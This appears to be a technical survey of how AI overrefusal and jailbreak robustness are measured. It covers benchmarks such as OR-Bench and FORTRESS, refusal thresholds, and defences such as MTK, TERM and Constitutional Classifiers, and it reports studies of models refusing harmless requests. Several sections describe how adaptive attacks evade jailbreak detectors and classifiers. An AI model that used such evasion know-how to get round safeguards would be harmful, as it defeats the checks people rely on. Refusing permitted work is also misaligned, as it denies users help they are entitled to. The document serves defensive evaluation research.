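Writing prompts by hand is slow, so Cui and colleagues automated the process for OR-Bench. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrite each one into five prompts that sounded risky but were meant to be harmless. Three other models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) then voted on whether each rewrite was safe, and the benchmark includes 80,000 that passed, along with about 600 harmful prompts. It also has a hard set of about 1,000 harmless prompts, each refused by at least three models from a group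 that included Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The researchers estimate that if 10% of the rewrites were harmful before the vote, only 1.8% would be harmful after it. They base this estimate on a check of 100 prompts. The correct label for each prompt was the majority label from three hired workers, one of the researchers and the model judges, so the judges' accuracy was measured partly against their own labels.

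Even a small share of mislabeled prompts can become a large share of the hard set, because models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. Suppose 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts, or 1,440, are harmful. If we assume, for illustration, that at least three models refuse 80% of those and 2% of the harmless ones, the pool for the hard set contains 1,152 harmful prompts and 1,571 harmless ones, making it 42% harmful.

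Human raters dispute many of the labels. *ORFuzz* (2025) reports that its raters classed about half of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless prompts as toxic, and that 32% had toxicity scores between 0.4 and 0.6, where no label is clearly right. Pan and colleagues found that in the internal representations of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, OR-Bench's hard prompts lie closer to harmful prompts than its other prompts do. That could mean the models misjudge the hard prompts, or that many of those prompts really are harmful.

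The raters probably applied a stricter standard than the models do. Mistral Large refused 72.8% of OR-Bench's harmful set but only 1.4% of the 80,000 prompts. If half of the 80,000 were as harmful as the harmful set, it should have refused about a third of them. The dispute is therefore mostly about where to draw the line for borderline requests, and a model whose developer draws it more strictly than OR-Bench's judges will seem to overrefuse. Claude 3 Opus, for example, refused 91.0% of the hard set, and Cui and colleagues rejected it as a judge because it called too many prompts harmful.

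### FORTRESS and its harmless twins

OR-Bench's harmful prompts are plain requests, whereas *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) uses attacks. Experienced red-teamers (people who test models by trying to break their safeguards) wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and paired each with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. One harmless prompt asks for the history of a famous 1950 robbery. The red-teamers spread their work evenly across several developers' models so that the prompts would not be unusually effective against one company's models.

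Each adversarial prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a reply contains specific harmful content. Three model judges answer the questions, and the reply's score is the percentage of questions that get a majority of yes votes. The risk score is the average over all prompts. The judges' verdicts agreed with human ones 89% of the time. A separate model, which was about 95% accurate, counts refusals of the harmless twins.

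The risk score counts partial failures, so a reply that triggers two of five questions adds 40% of a full failure. This makes it different from an attack success rate, and separations computed from it are approximate. The twins also differ from the attacks in both style and purpose, so a model could do well by recognising a jailbreak's style without judging whether the request is harmful.

Other benchmarks have adopted the paired design. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) has 1,235 adversarial tasks in English and Korean, each with a harmless counterpart, so researchers can compare how the same safeguards perform across languages and national settings.

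### The correlation across models

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families, all from 2024 or earlier. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones. The Spearman rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, on a scale where 1 means both rates rank the models in the same order, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

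Mislabeled prompts could produce some of this correlation. Suppose 40% of a supposedly harmless set is harmful, and two models each refuse 5% of the truly harmless prompts. If one refuses 60% of the harmful prompts and the other 95%, their measured overrefusal will be 27% and 41%. The safer model would appear to overrefuse more, although both refuse truly harmless prompts at the same rate.

Wrong labels can't be the main explanation, because the correlation barely changes on the full set of 80,000 prompts, where they should be much rarer. The correlation on that set is about 0.88 across the 20 models with published rates.

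FORTRESS also suggests a trade-off. Knight and colleagues describe lower-risk models as tending to overrefuse more, but they give no correlation coefficient. The scores for 26 models on the benchmark's leaderboard, Scale AI's *Fortress*, give a coefficient of about 0.78.

The most recent of these results comes from *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), which generates new prompts instead of reusing a public list. A language model writes harmful prompts based on documented AI incidents and earlier attacks, and harmless ones based on Wikipedia articles and existing benchmarks. Automatic checks remove prompts that are off-topic or have doubtful labels. Three small models answer the candidates during generation, and their answers steer the generator towards prompts that are neither trivially easy nor impossible. The researchers then select the prompts that best distinguish between models,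 leaving 1,768 harmful and 684 harmless ones.

Across 24 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.836, though the rates in the paper's full results table give about 0.77). The models that the paper calls GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 are the smaller versions, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the result, since two human annotators each checked 200 of the harmless prompts and agreed that 198 were harmless.

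Deniz and colleagues conclude that current training can't separate the two kinds of prompt, and they describe refusal as a single axis. The correlation doesn't support such a strong claim.

### What a correlation between models can establish

Suppose three models have the same separation of 2 but different thresholds. The model that refuses the largest share of harmful prompts also refuses the largest share of harmless ones. Now suppose developers increase the second model's separation to 2.5 and the third's to 3, but raise both thresholds so that each model still refuses the same share of harmful prompts as before.

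| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused, all separations 2 | Harmless refused, separations 2, 2.5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.3% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| B | 84.1% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| C | 69.1% | 6.7% | 0.6% |

The rank correlation is 1 in both cases. Model C has cut its overrefusal by a factor of 11 without becoming less safe, but the correlation is unchanged because the models are still in the same order. A high correlation is therefore consistent with nobody being able to improve separation, and also with developers improving it a great deal and using the gains differently.

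FORTRESS shows how much thresholds can matter. Of the 26 models on its leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score (13.0) and the highest overrefusal (21.1%), while DeepSeek R1 had the highest risk score (74.4) and the lowest overrefusal (0.5%). The separation works out to 1.9 for both. By this estimate, they were equally good at distinguishing attacks from harmless requests and differed only in how readily they refused.

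The correlation also comes from fewer than 24 independent cases, because only eight developers made the 24 models in SSP-Bench and five of the models belong to one family, Qwen 3.5. All five refuse at least 98% of harmful prompts and at least 16% of harmless ones, presumably because they share much of their training.

Cui and colleagues compared the same models with and without a system prompt that asked for helpful and safe answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the prompt raised refusals by about 35 percentage points for harmful prompts and 55 for hard harmless ones, and the separation stayed at 1.4. In Mistral Large, refusals rose by about 20 and 10 points, and the separation rose from 1.9 to about 2.3. This kind of instruction therefore made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse more of both kinds of prompt, much as a lower threshold for refusal would, while it made Mistral Large better at distinguishing harmful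 prompts from harmless ones.

### Whether newer models separate the two better

We can repeat this calculation for successive releases using published rates. The first comparison covers older models from OR-Bench and gives separations for both the hard set and the full 80,000 prompts.

| Model | Harmful answered | Hard set refused | d′ | Full set refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 5.3% | 57.4% | 1.4 | 34.7% | 2.0 |
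| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 37.9% | 12.7% | 1.4 | 0.9% | 2.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.3% | 96.0% | 1.0 | 13.9% | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.3% | 37.7% | 1.1 | 2.2% | 2.8 |

On the hard set, both updates look like they changed only the threshold for refusing. OpenAI and Meta cut overrefusal sharply, but their models complied with more harmful requests. On the full set, GPT-3.5 Turbo became better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, while Llama became worse, though the figure for Llama 2 depends on about two harmful prompts.

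The hard set distorts the comparison because its prompts were selected partly by whether some of the tested models refused them. Refusals by the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo were used in the selection, but those by the March 2023 version were not, which makes the newer model's overrefusal look worse relative to the older one's. The same problem affects Claude 3 Opus, which refused 91.0% of the hard set but only 9.0% of the full one. Its separation on the hard set is 0.7, compared with 2.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and selection may account for much of the apparent improvement from Opus to Sonnet.

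FORTRESS avoids this problem because people wrote its harmless prompts and didn't select them based on whether models refused them. The table shows pairs and series of models from 2024 and 2025, ordered from older to newer.

| Models | Risk score | Harmless refused | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4 | 13.0 → 38.0 → 24.4 | 21.1% → 4.5% → 5.0% | 1.9 → 2.0 → 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro | 53.9 → 61.7 | 3.2% → 1.6% | 1.8 → 1.9 |
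| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 47.2 → 53.0 | 1.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 1.8 |
| o1 and o3 | 19.4 → 16.0 | 5.1% → 7.4% | 2.5 → 2.4 |

From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7, Anthropic almost entirely just shifted the refusal threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 then recovered more than half of the lost safety with very little extra overrefusal, so it was modestly better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. Google's gain in separation is too small to mean much. GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4o on both errors, which a threshold change alone can't cause. OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, separated the prompts better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did, but o3 was no better than o1.

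On SSP-Bench, which covers somewhat newer models, GPT-5 mini refused 96.9% of harmful prompts and 7.2% of harmless ones, compared with 68.0% and 3.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 mini overrefuses slightly more, but it is far better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, with a separation of 3.3 compared with 2.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 3.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 32.2% for Haiku 3.5, but it also refused fewer harmful ones, 93.2% compared with 99.3%. Its separation was higher, at 3.3 compared with 2.9.

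These gains are less certain than they look, because the paper gives two sets of safety rates. In its comparison of judges, GPT-4o refuses or safely handles 42.0% of harmful prompts instead of 68.0%, and Haiku 4.5 does so for 89.1% instead of 93.2%. With those rates, OpenAI's gain is even larger and Anthropic's almost disappears. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, both open Google models, the separation falls from 3.8 to 2.9 on one set of rates but rises from 1.6 to 2.4 on the other.

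Newer models often separate harmful from harmless prompts better than older ones, but not reliably. Some of the best-known reductions in overrefusal, such as those in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came largely from a higher threshold for refusing.

### Figures from developers

Anthropic's own tests suggest much greater separation in its 2026 models. With claude.ai's system prompt, the separation is about 4.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 5.3 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 made fewer errors of both kinds, so a different threshold alone can't explain its advantage. However, error rates are so low that a few replies can noticeably change the estimate.

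These values aren't comparable with those on FORTRESS, where every harmful prompt is an attack. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) gives a developer's own FORTRESS results, with a risk score of 44.6 and an overrefusal rate of 2.6% for the model alone. With the system message that the company adds automatically, the risk score falls to 33.0 and overrefusal rises to 3.6%. The report calls the second result exceptionally good, but the separation rises only from 2.1 to 2.2. Most of the extra safety comes from a lower threshold for refusing, though this increases overrefusal by just five prompts out of 500.

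This is a good trade-off for the developer, and a small change in the threshold can produce it whenever a model already refuses very few harmless prompts.

*RefusalBench* (2026) notes that companies now compete on low overrefusal, yet no shared evidence supports their claims for scientific work. It tests 19 models on biology prompts in matched sets of three, which keep the task the same and change only the biological target and its level of risk. It uses Youden's J to measure how well a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. For two groups, J is the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses 60% of both has a J of 0, while one that refuses 50% of harmful prompts and no harmless ones has a J of 0.5. A ranking by refusal rate alone would put the first model ahead.

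The figures also depend on whether a test includes the filters around a model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) examines 16 deployed configurations and counts refusals by the model separately from blocks by the provider. Users encounter both, so a low overrefusal rate measured without the filters may not reflect any product they can use.

### Tests that are too easy, too old or too plain

Even a well-designed test becomes less useful as models improve. *ORFuzz* found that three open models, Mistral v0.3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen 2.5, refused none of XSTest's harmless prompts. The separation can't be computed from a refusal rate of zero, because z(0) is infinite. A zero can also hide real differences between models, since a model that refuses 1% of such prompts has about an 8% chance of refusing none of the 250 in the test.

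A public benchmark can also leak into training data, so that a model learns the right replies to particular prompts. Five models in SSP-Bench, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, scored at least 93% on an existing safety leaderboard but handled fewer than 70% of the fresh harmful prompts safely. Leakage may explain part of the gap, but Deniz and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between the two rankings to how the leaderboard combines its tests. It averages seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two tests of whether its output contains offensive language. Models rank differently on these two abilities, and the average matched the fresh results no better than chance. The seven refusal tests alone agreed with the fresh results fairly well (0.67 on Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement).

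Overrefusal rankings were about as consistent, with an agreement of 0.65 between old and new prompts. XSTest was the exception and had no clear relation to the new results, perhaps because it is too easy for most current models.

A benchmark's harmful prompts matter as much as its benign ones. XSTest and OR-Bench use plain requests, which can hide a narrow safety margin. On OR-Bench, GPT-4o looked safer than Llama 3.1 405B, answering 15.1% of harmful prompts to Llama's 21.0%. On FORTRESS the order is reversed, with risk scores of 47.2 for GPT-4o and 20.6 for Llama. Differences in topic explain some of the reversal, since both models answered a large share of OR-Bench's sexual prompts and FORTRESS has none. Still, a developer who judged GPT-4o by plain requests would probably have overestimated its safety margin.

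Researchers sometimes break up the pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that make a joint benchmark useful. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the 500 adversarial prompts from FORTRESS without their harmless counterparts and measures overrefusal on other benchmarks. Ri and colleagues also combine FORTRESS's adversarial prompts with harmless prompts from elsewhere. This approach still detects a model that refuses everything, but the harmful and harmless prompts then differ in topic and style, so a model can tell them apart by those differences alone.

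The FORTRESS leaderboard has a related gap because its longer chart, which includes newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6, gives only risk scores. Scale AI lists both scores only for the 26 models above. The lowest risk score on the longer chart is 8.2, compared with 13.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without an overrefusal rate for the lowest-scoring model, a reader can't tell whether it is better at recognising attacks or just refuses more.

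FORTRESS also uses fixed, single-message attacks. An attacker who is refused can try something else, so a low risk score on these 500 prompts is only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

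## Do joint improvements hold against attackers who adapt?

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence it faces. It can succeed against a method that stopped every attack on a fixed list. A method can reduce both errors on such a list and still leave the model easier to attack.

Suppose a model tracks two signs of harm, x for alarming wording and y for a harmful goal, and refuses when x + y exceeds 4. To reduce overrefusal, the developer changes the model to refuse when y exceeds 2 instead.

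| Prompt | (x, y) | Old rule: x + y > 4 | New rule: y > 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | (3, 1.5) | 4.5, refuses | 1.5, answers |
| Plain harmful request | (3, 3) | 6, refuses | 3, refuses |
| Harmful, with an attack from the list | (0, 3) | 3, answers | 3, refuses |
| Harmful, with a new attack | (3, 1.8) | 4.8, refuses | 1.8, answers |

A developer who tests only the first three prompts will see the new rule correct both of the old rule's mistakes. But an attacker who changes only y had to lower it by 2 to get the plain request through under the old rule, and has to lower it by only 1 under the new one. The new attack is also close to the borderline prompt, so the old rule's overrefusal helped block it.

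### Repeated attempts

An attacker who knows nothing about the defence can still keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a fix for overrefusal raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 1% to 3%. A test with 100 harmful prompts would show about two extra failures, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. But over 50 attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rises from 39% to 78%. The attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success before the fix and 23 after it.

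Under the bell-curve assumption, moving the refusal threshold by 0.45 standard deviations is enough to cause this. The same move would cut a 10% overrefusal rate to about 4%, so the benefit would be much easier to see than the harm.

Real attempts are not independent, and this can help either side. Suppose 2% of harmful requests succeed half the time and the rest never succeed. The average is still 1% per attempt, but 50 attempts will get answers to only about 2% of the requests. But attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public contest to break a guarded model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If success had been equally likely every day, the chance of all four successes coming in the last two days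 would have been less than 1%. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, so extra effort may explain part of the pattern.

### What the joint improvements have faced

Most methods reported to reduce both errors, including LLM-VA and HARC, have not been tested against attackers who know how they work. LLM-VA's developers say that attacks on the model's judgement of harm remain an unresolved risk.

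The main training methods were not tested against adaptive attackers either. Training without apologies, training on refusal triggers and MOSR were tested only on existing benchmarks and known attacks, and RASS was not tested on any harmful prompts after training. SEAR came closest to an adaptive test, because one of the attacks used against it targeted the reasoning that SEAR trains.

Automated attacks that keep rewriting a request are a partial substitute for attackers who adapt to the design of the defence, because they adjust only to the model's replies. They can still reveal a lost safety margin, as they did when Xiong and colleagues steered Llama 2 towards compliance.

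### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested their defence, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), on both adaptive attacks and borderline prompts. MTK is a detector that reads a model's activations and blocks prompts that look like jailbreaks. It relies on the idea that a jailbreak is a disguised harmful request, so the activations it produces should resemble those of harmful prompts in some layers, then move towards those of harmless prompts in later layers as the model prepares to comply.

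MTK compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, then records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. In a simplified version that uses only the single nearest harmless prompt, a harmless prompt in a four-layer model might produce the ranks 1, 1, 2 and 1, and a jailbreak 3, 40, 25 and 2. An anomaly detector trained only on sequences from harmless prompts then flags unusual sequences, so MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks.

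The researchers assumed an attacker with full access to the model and the detector. They adapted GCG, a family of attacks that optimise a suffix, to evade each detector. Every detector had a threshold meant to flag 5% of everyday harmless prompts. The table shows how often an attack both jailbroke the model and escaped detection.

| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 78% | 90% |
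| SaP | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 17% | 13% |

MTK did far better than the other detectors, but an attack success rate of 17% still gives an attacker an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Some of MTK's advantage may also come from a weakness in the attack. Ranks change in jumps, so the attacker could not optimise against them directly and had to use a smooth substitute, which may have worked poorly. Zhang and colleagues tried three substitutes and acknowledge that future attacks might defeat the method. Both models date from 2023.

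In a separate test with ordinary GCG attacks, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged 2% of borderline prompts from OR-Bench. SelfDefend, which uses a second language model as a judge, caught 99% but flagged 55% of the borderline prompts. SmoothLLM, which checks whether small changes to a prompt alter the reply, caught 95% and flagged 4%.

These figures give MTK a separation (d′) of 3.7. Its detection rate against the adaptive attack on Llama 2 was only 76%, which lowers the separation to 2.8 if it still flags 2% of borderline prompts. The 2% may be too low, because OR-Bench also supplied 200 of MTK's harmless reference prompts. Since a detector can only add refusals, MTK can't reduce Llama 2's own refusals of borderline prompts.

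MTK's threshold matters most when jailbreaks are rare. It caught 93% of ordinary GCG attacks when set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. If a service received a million requests, including 1,000 jailbreaks, the 5% setting would catch 930 jailbreaks and block about 50,000 harmless requests. The 0.1% setting would block about 1,000 harmless requests but miss 810 jailbreaks.

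### TERM

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, report larger joint gains, but only against fixed attacks. TERM works while the model writes its reply. For each token, a model spreads its attention over earlier tokens in shares p₁ to p_K that add up to 1. TERM measures how evenly it does so with the normalised entropy

H = −(1/log K) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when every token gets the same share. With four tokens and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H is 0.68.

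TERM measures this spread at the end of the prompt and uses it as a baseline. If attention during the reply becomes more diffuse than the baseline and stays that way, a control signal C rises from 0 towards 1. TERM then multiplies one layer's adjustment to the most recent tokens by

ω = 1 − βC,

with a minimum of −1. In Llama 3.1 8B, β is 9, so a C of 0.02 leaves 82% of the adjustment in place, while a C of 0.2 gives −0.8 and reverses most of it. TERM uses no refusal direction, so the effect depends on what the layer was about to do.

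The table shows averages over seven attack families and over the harmless prompts in XSTest and OKTest.

| Model | Attacks blocked | Harmless refused | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% → 97.0% | 5.6% → 1.4% | 1.3 → 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.4% → 98.4% | 5.0% → 0.6% | 1.4 → 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% → 89.3% | 13.7% → 6.8% | 0.6 → 2.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.7% → 79.1% | 2.9% → 7.4% | 2.5 → 2.3 |
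| Qwen3.5 9B | 94.6% → 95.6% | 7.8% → 7.7% | 3.0 → 3.1 |

The first three models improved greatly, and the baseline seems essential. Without it, Llama 3.1 still blocked 93.7% of attacks but refused 77.8% of the harmless prompts. The overrefusal figures for Llama 3.1 are probably somewhat optimistic, because the chosen settings gave the lowest XSTest refusal rate in the sensitivity tests. Changing β and the other control parameters raised that rate to as much as 6%, adjusting more of the recent tokens raised it to as much as 15.6%, and adjusting the last layer instead raised it above 96%.

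The gains did not carry over to every newer model. TERM mainly made Qwen3 14B refuse more prompts of both kinds, harmful and harmless. The paper's combined score, the share of attacks blocked minus the share of harmless prompts refused, still rose from 69.8 to 71.7 because the first share rose by more percentage points than the second. Qwen3.5 9B blocked nearly all of these attacks without TERM, which left little room for improvement on this list.

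Dang and colleagues also tracked how TERM changed the outcome of each of 650 attack prompts on Qwen3 14B. TERM blocked 103 prompts that had succeeded before, but let through 56 that the model had blocked. Fewer attacks succeeded overall, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can choose among the 56.

The researchers tested every defence in the comparison on the same prewritten attack prompts, so none of the attacks were tailored to TERM. They leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work. Until someone tests whether an attacker can succeed without making attention more diffuse, the separations in the table apply only to these seven families.

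### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate from the model and screen its conversations, have had the most extensive adaptive testing. Anthropic writes a constitution, a list of rules for what content to allow and block, and has Claude generate training examples from it. The classifiers learn from these examples to block a narrow class of content, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

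The first version has since been superseded, but it shows how a fix for overrefusal can change a system after people have tested it. In the original trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that used classifiers to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None found a universal jailbreak, defined in the trial as a single strategy that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised it and tested the new version on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks. Their success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them, while refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

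In the public contest that followed, 339 serious participants spent about 3,700 hours on attacks, and one found a universal jailbreak. This doesn't prove that reducing overrefusal made the jailbreak possible, because the contest used different questions and attracted more people. The automated test could not have settled that question either, because its attacks did not adapt after failing.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the next generation, which reads each reply together with the request, making disguised content easier to recognise. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's activations, checks every conversation and adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores.

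The researchers paid people to attack four versions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got substantially detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Reads request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
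| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

No one found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model.

Reading requests and replies together seems to have reduced both errors, since vulnerabilities per attempt fell by half and refusals also fell. The evidence that the final version is more robust is weaker. If it were no more robust than the previous design, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 independent attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. It refuses slightly more traffic than the two-stage version without a probe, and its clearest advantage is that it costs less to run.

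Paid attackers can also miss jailbreaks that experts find. Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But when the researchers rebuilt the previous design for the new comparison, it refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop does not come from the new architecture. A different threshold may explain part of the drop, because the researchers set the rebuilt version to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations.

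Some users can also face a high refusal rate even when the rate across all traffic is low. If one request in 200 comes from legitimate research close to the forbidden topics, and only those requests are refused, then an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means that 10% of them are refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

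### A second threshold

A screen with its own information can reduce both overrefusal and successful attacks, as long as the attacker does not defeat it. Suppose a model refuses 2% of borderline prompts and answers 10% of attacks, while a separate screen flags 1% of borderline prompts and misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, an attack gets past both only 1% of the time. The developer can then give up some of this protection to reduce overrefusal, loosening the model until it refuses only 0.5% of borderline prompts on its own.

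| Set-up | Borderline refused | Attacks answered | Attacks answered if the screen fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2.0% | 10% | – |
| Model with screen | 3.0% | 1% | 10% |
| Loosened model with screen | 1.5% | 2.2% | 22% |

The loosened model with a screen makes fewer errors of both kinds than the original model. But if an attacker finds a way past the screen, the loosened model answers 22% of attacks, compared with 10% for the original. The joint improvement depends on the screen and the model failing on different attacks, and an adaptive attacker looks for a single attack that defeats both.

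Some evidence suggests that different kinds of screen make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the probe's scores matched an external classifier's less closely than two external classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The attacks were fixed, so this result doesn't show how well the combination would work against someone trying to defeat both parts at once.

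When the second threshold screens only for a narrow class of content, it has little effect on most users, because their requests are far from it. For a chemist or virologist, the second threshold involves the same trade-off as the model's own. Detecting signs of an attack, as MTK does, causes problems for a different set of legitimate requests. Most contain no disguise, but some role-play looks like one, and Zhang and colleagues expect some false alarms on role-play and sarcasm.

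Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers for its Fable models to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It argues that many jailbreaks are narrow and get only as far as this margin, not to the dangerous requests beyond it. A wider margin therefore makes a small bypass less serious, but it also causes more refusals for honest users.

The biology update of August 2026 narrowed that band. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, retrained the classifier, and says it now better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones. Anthropic also moved the boundary, so both separation and threshold changed. SecurityWeek reported that before Fable 5's launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Those tests predate the update, and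 Anthropic's announcement of the update includes no red-teaming results for the retrained classifier. It is therefore unclear how much of the 85% fall in blocked biology requests came from better recognition and how much from a smaller margin.
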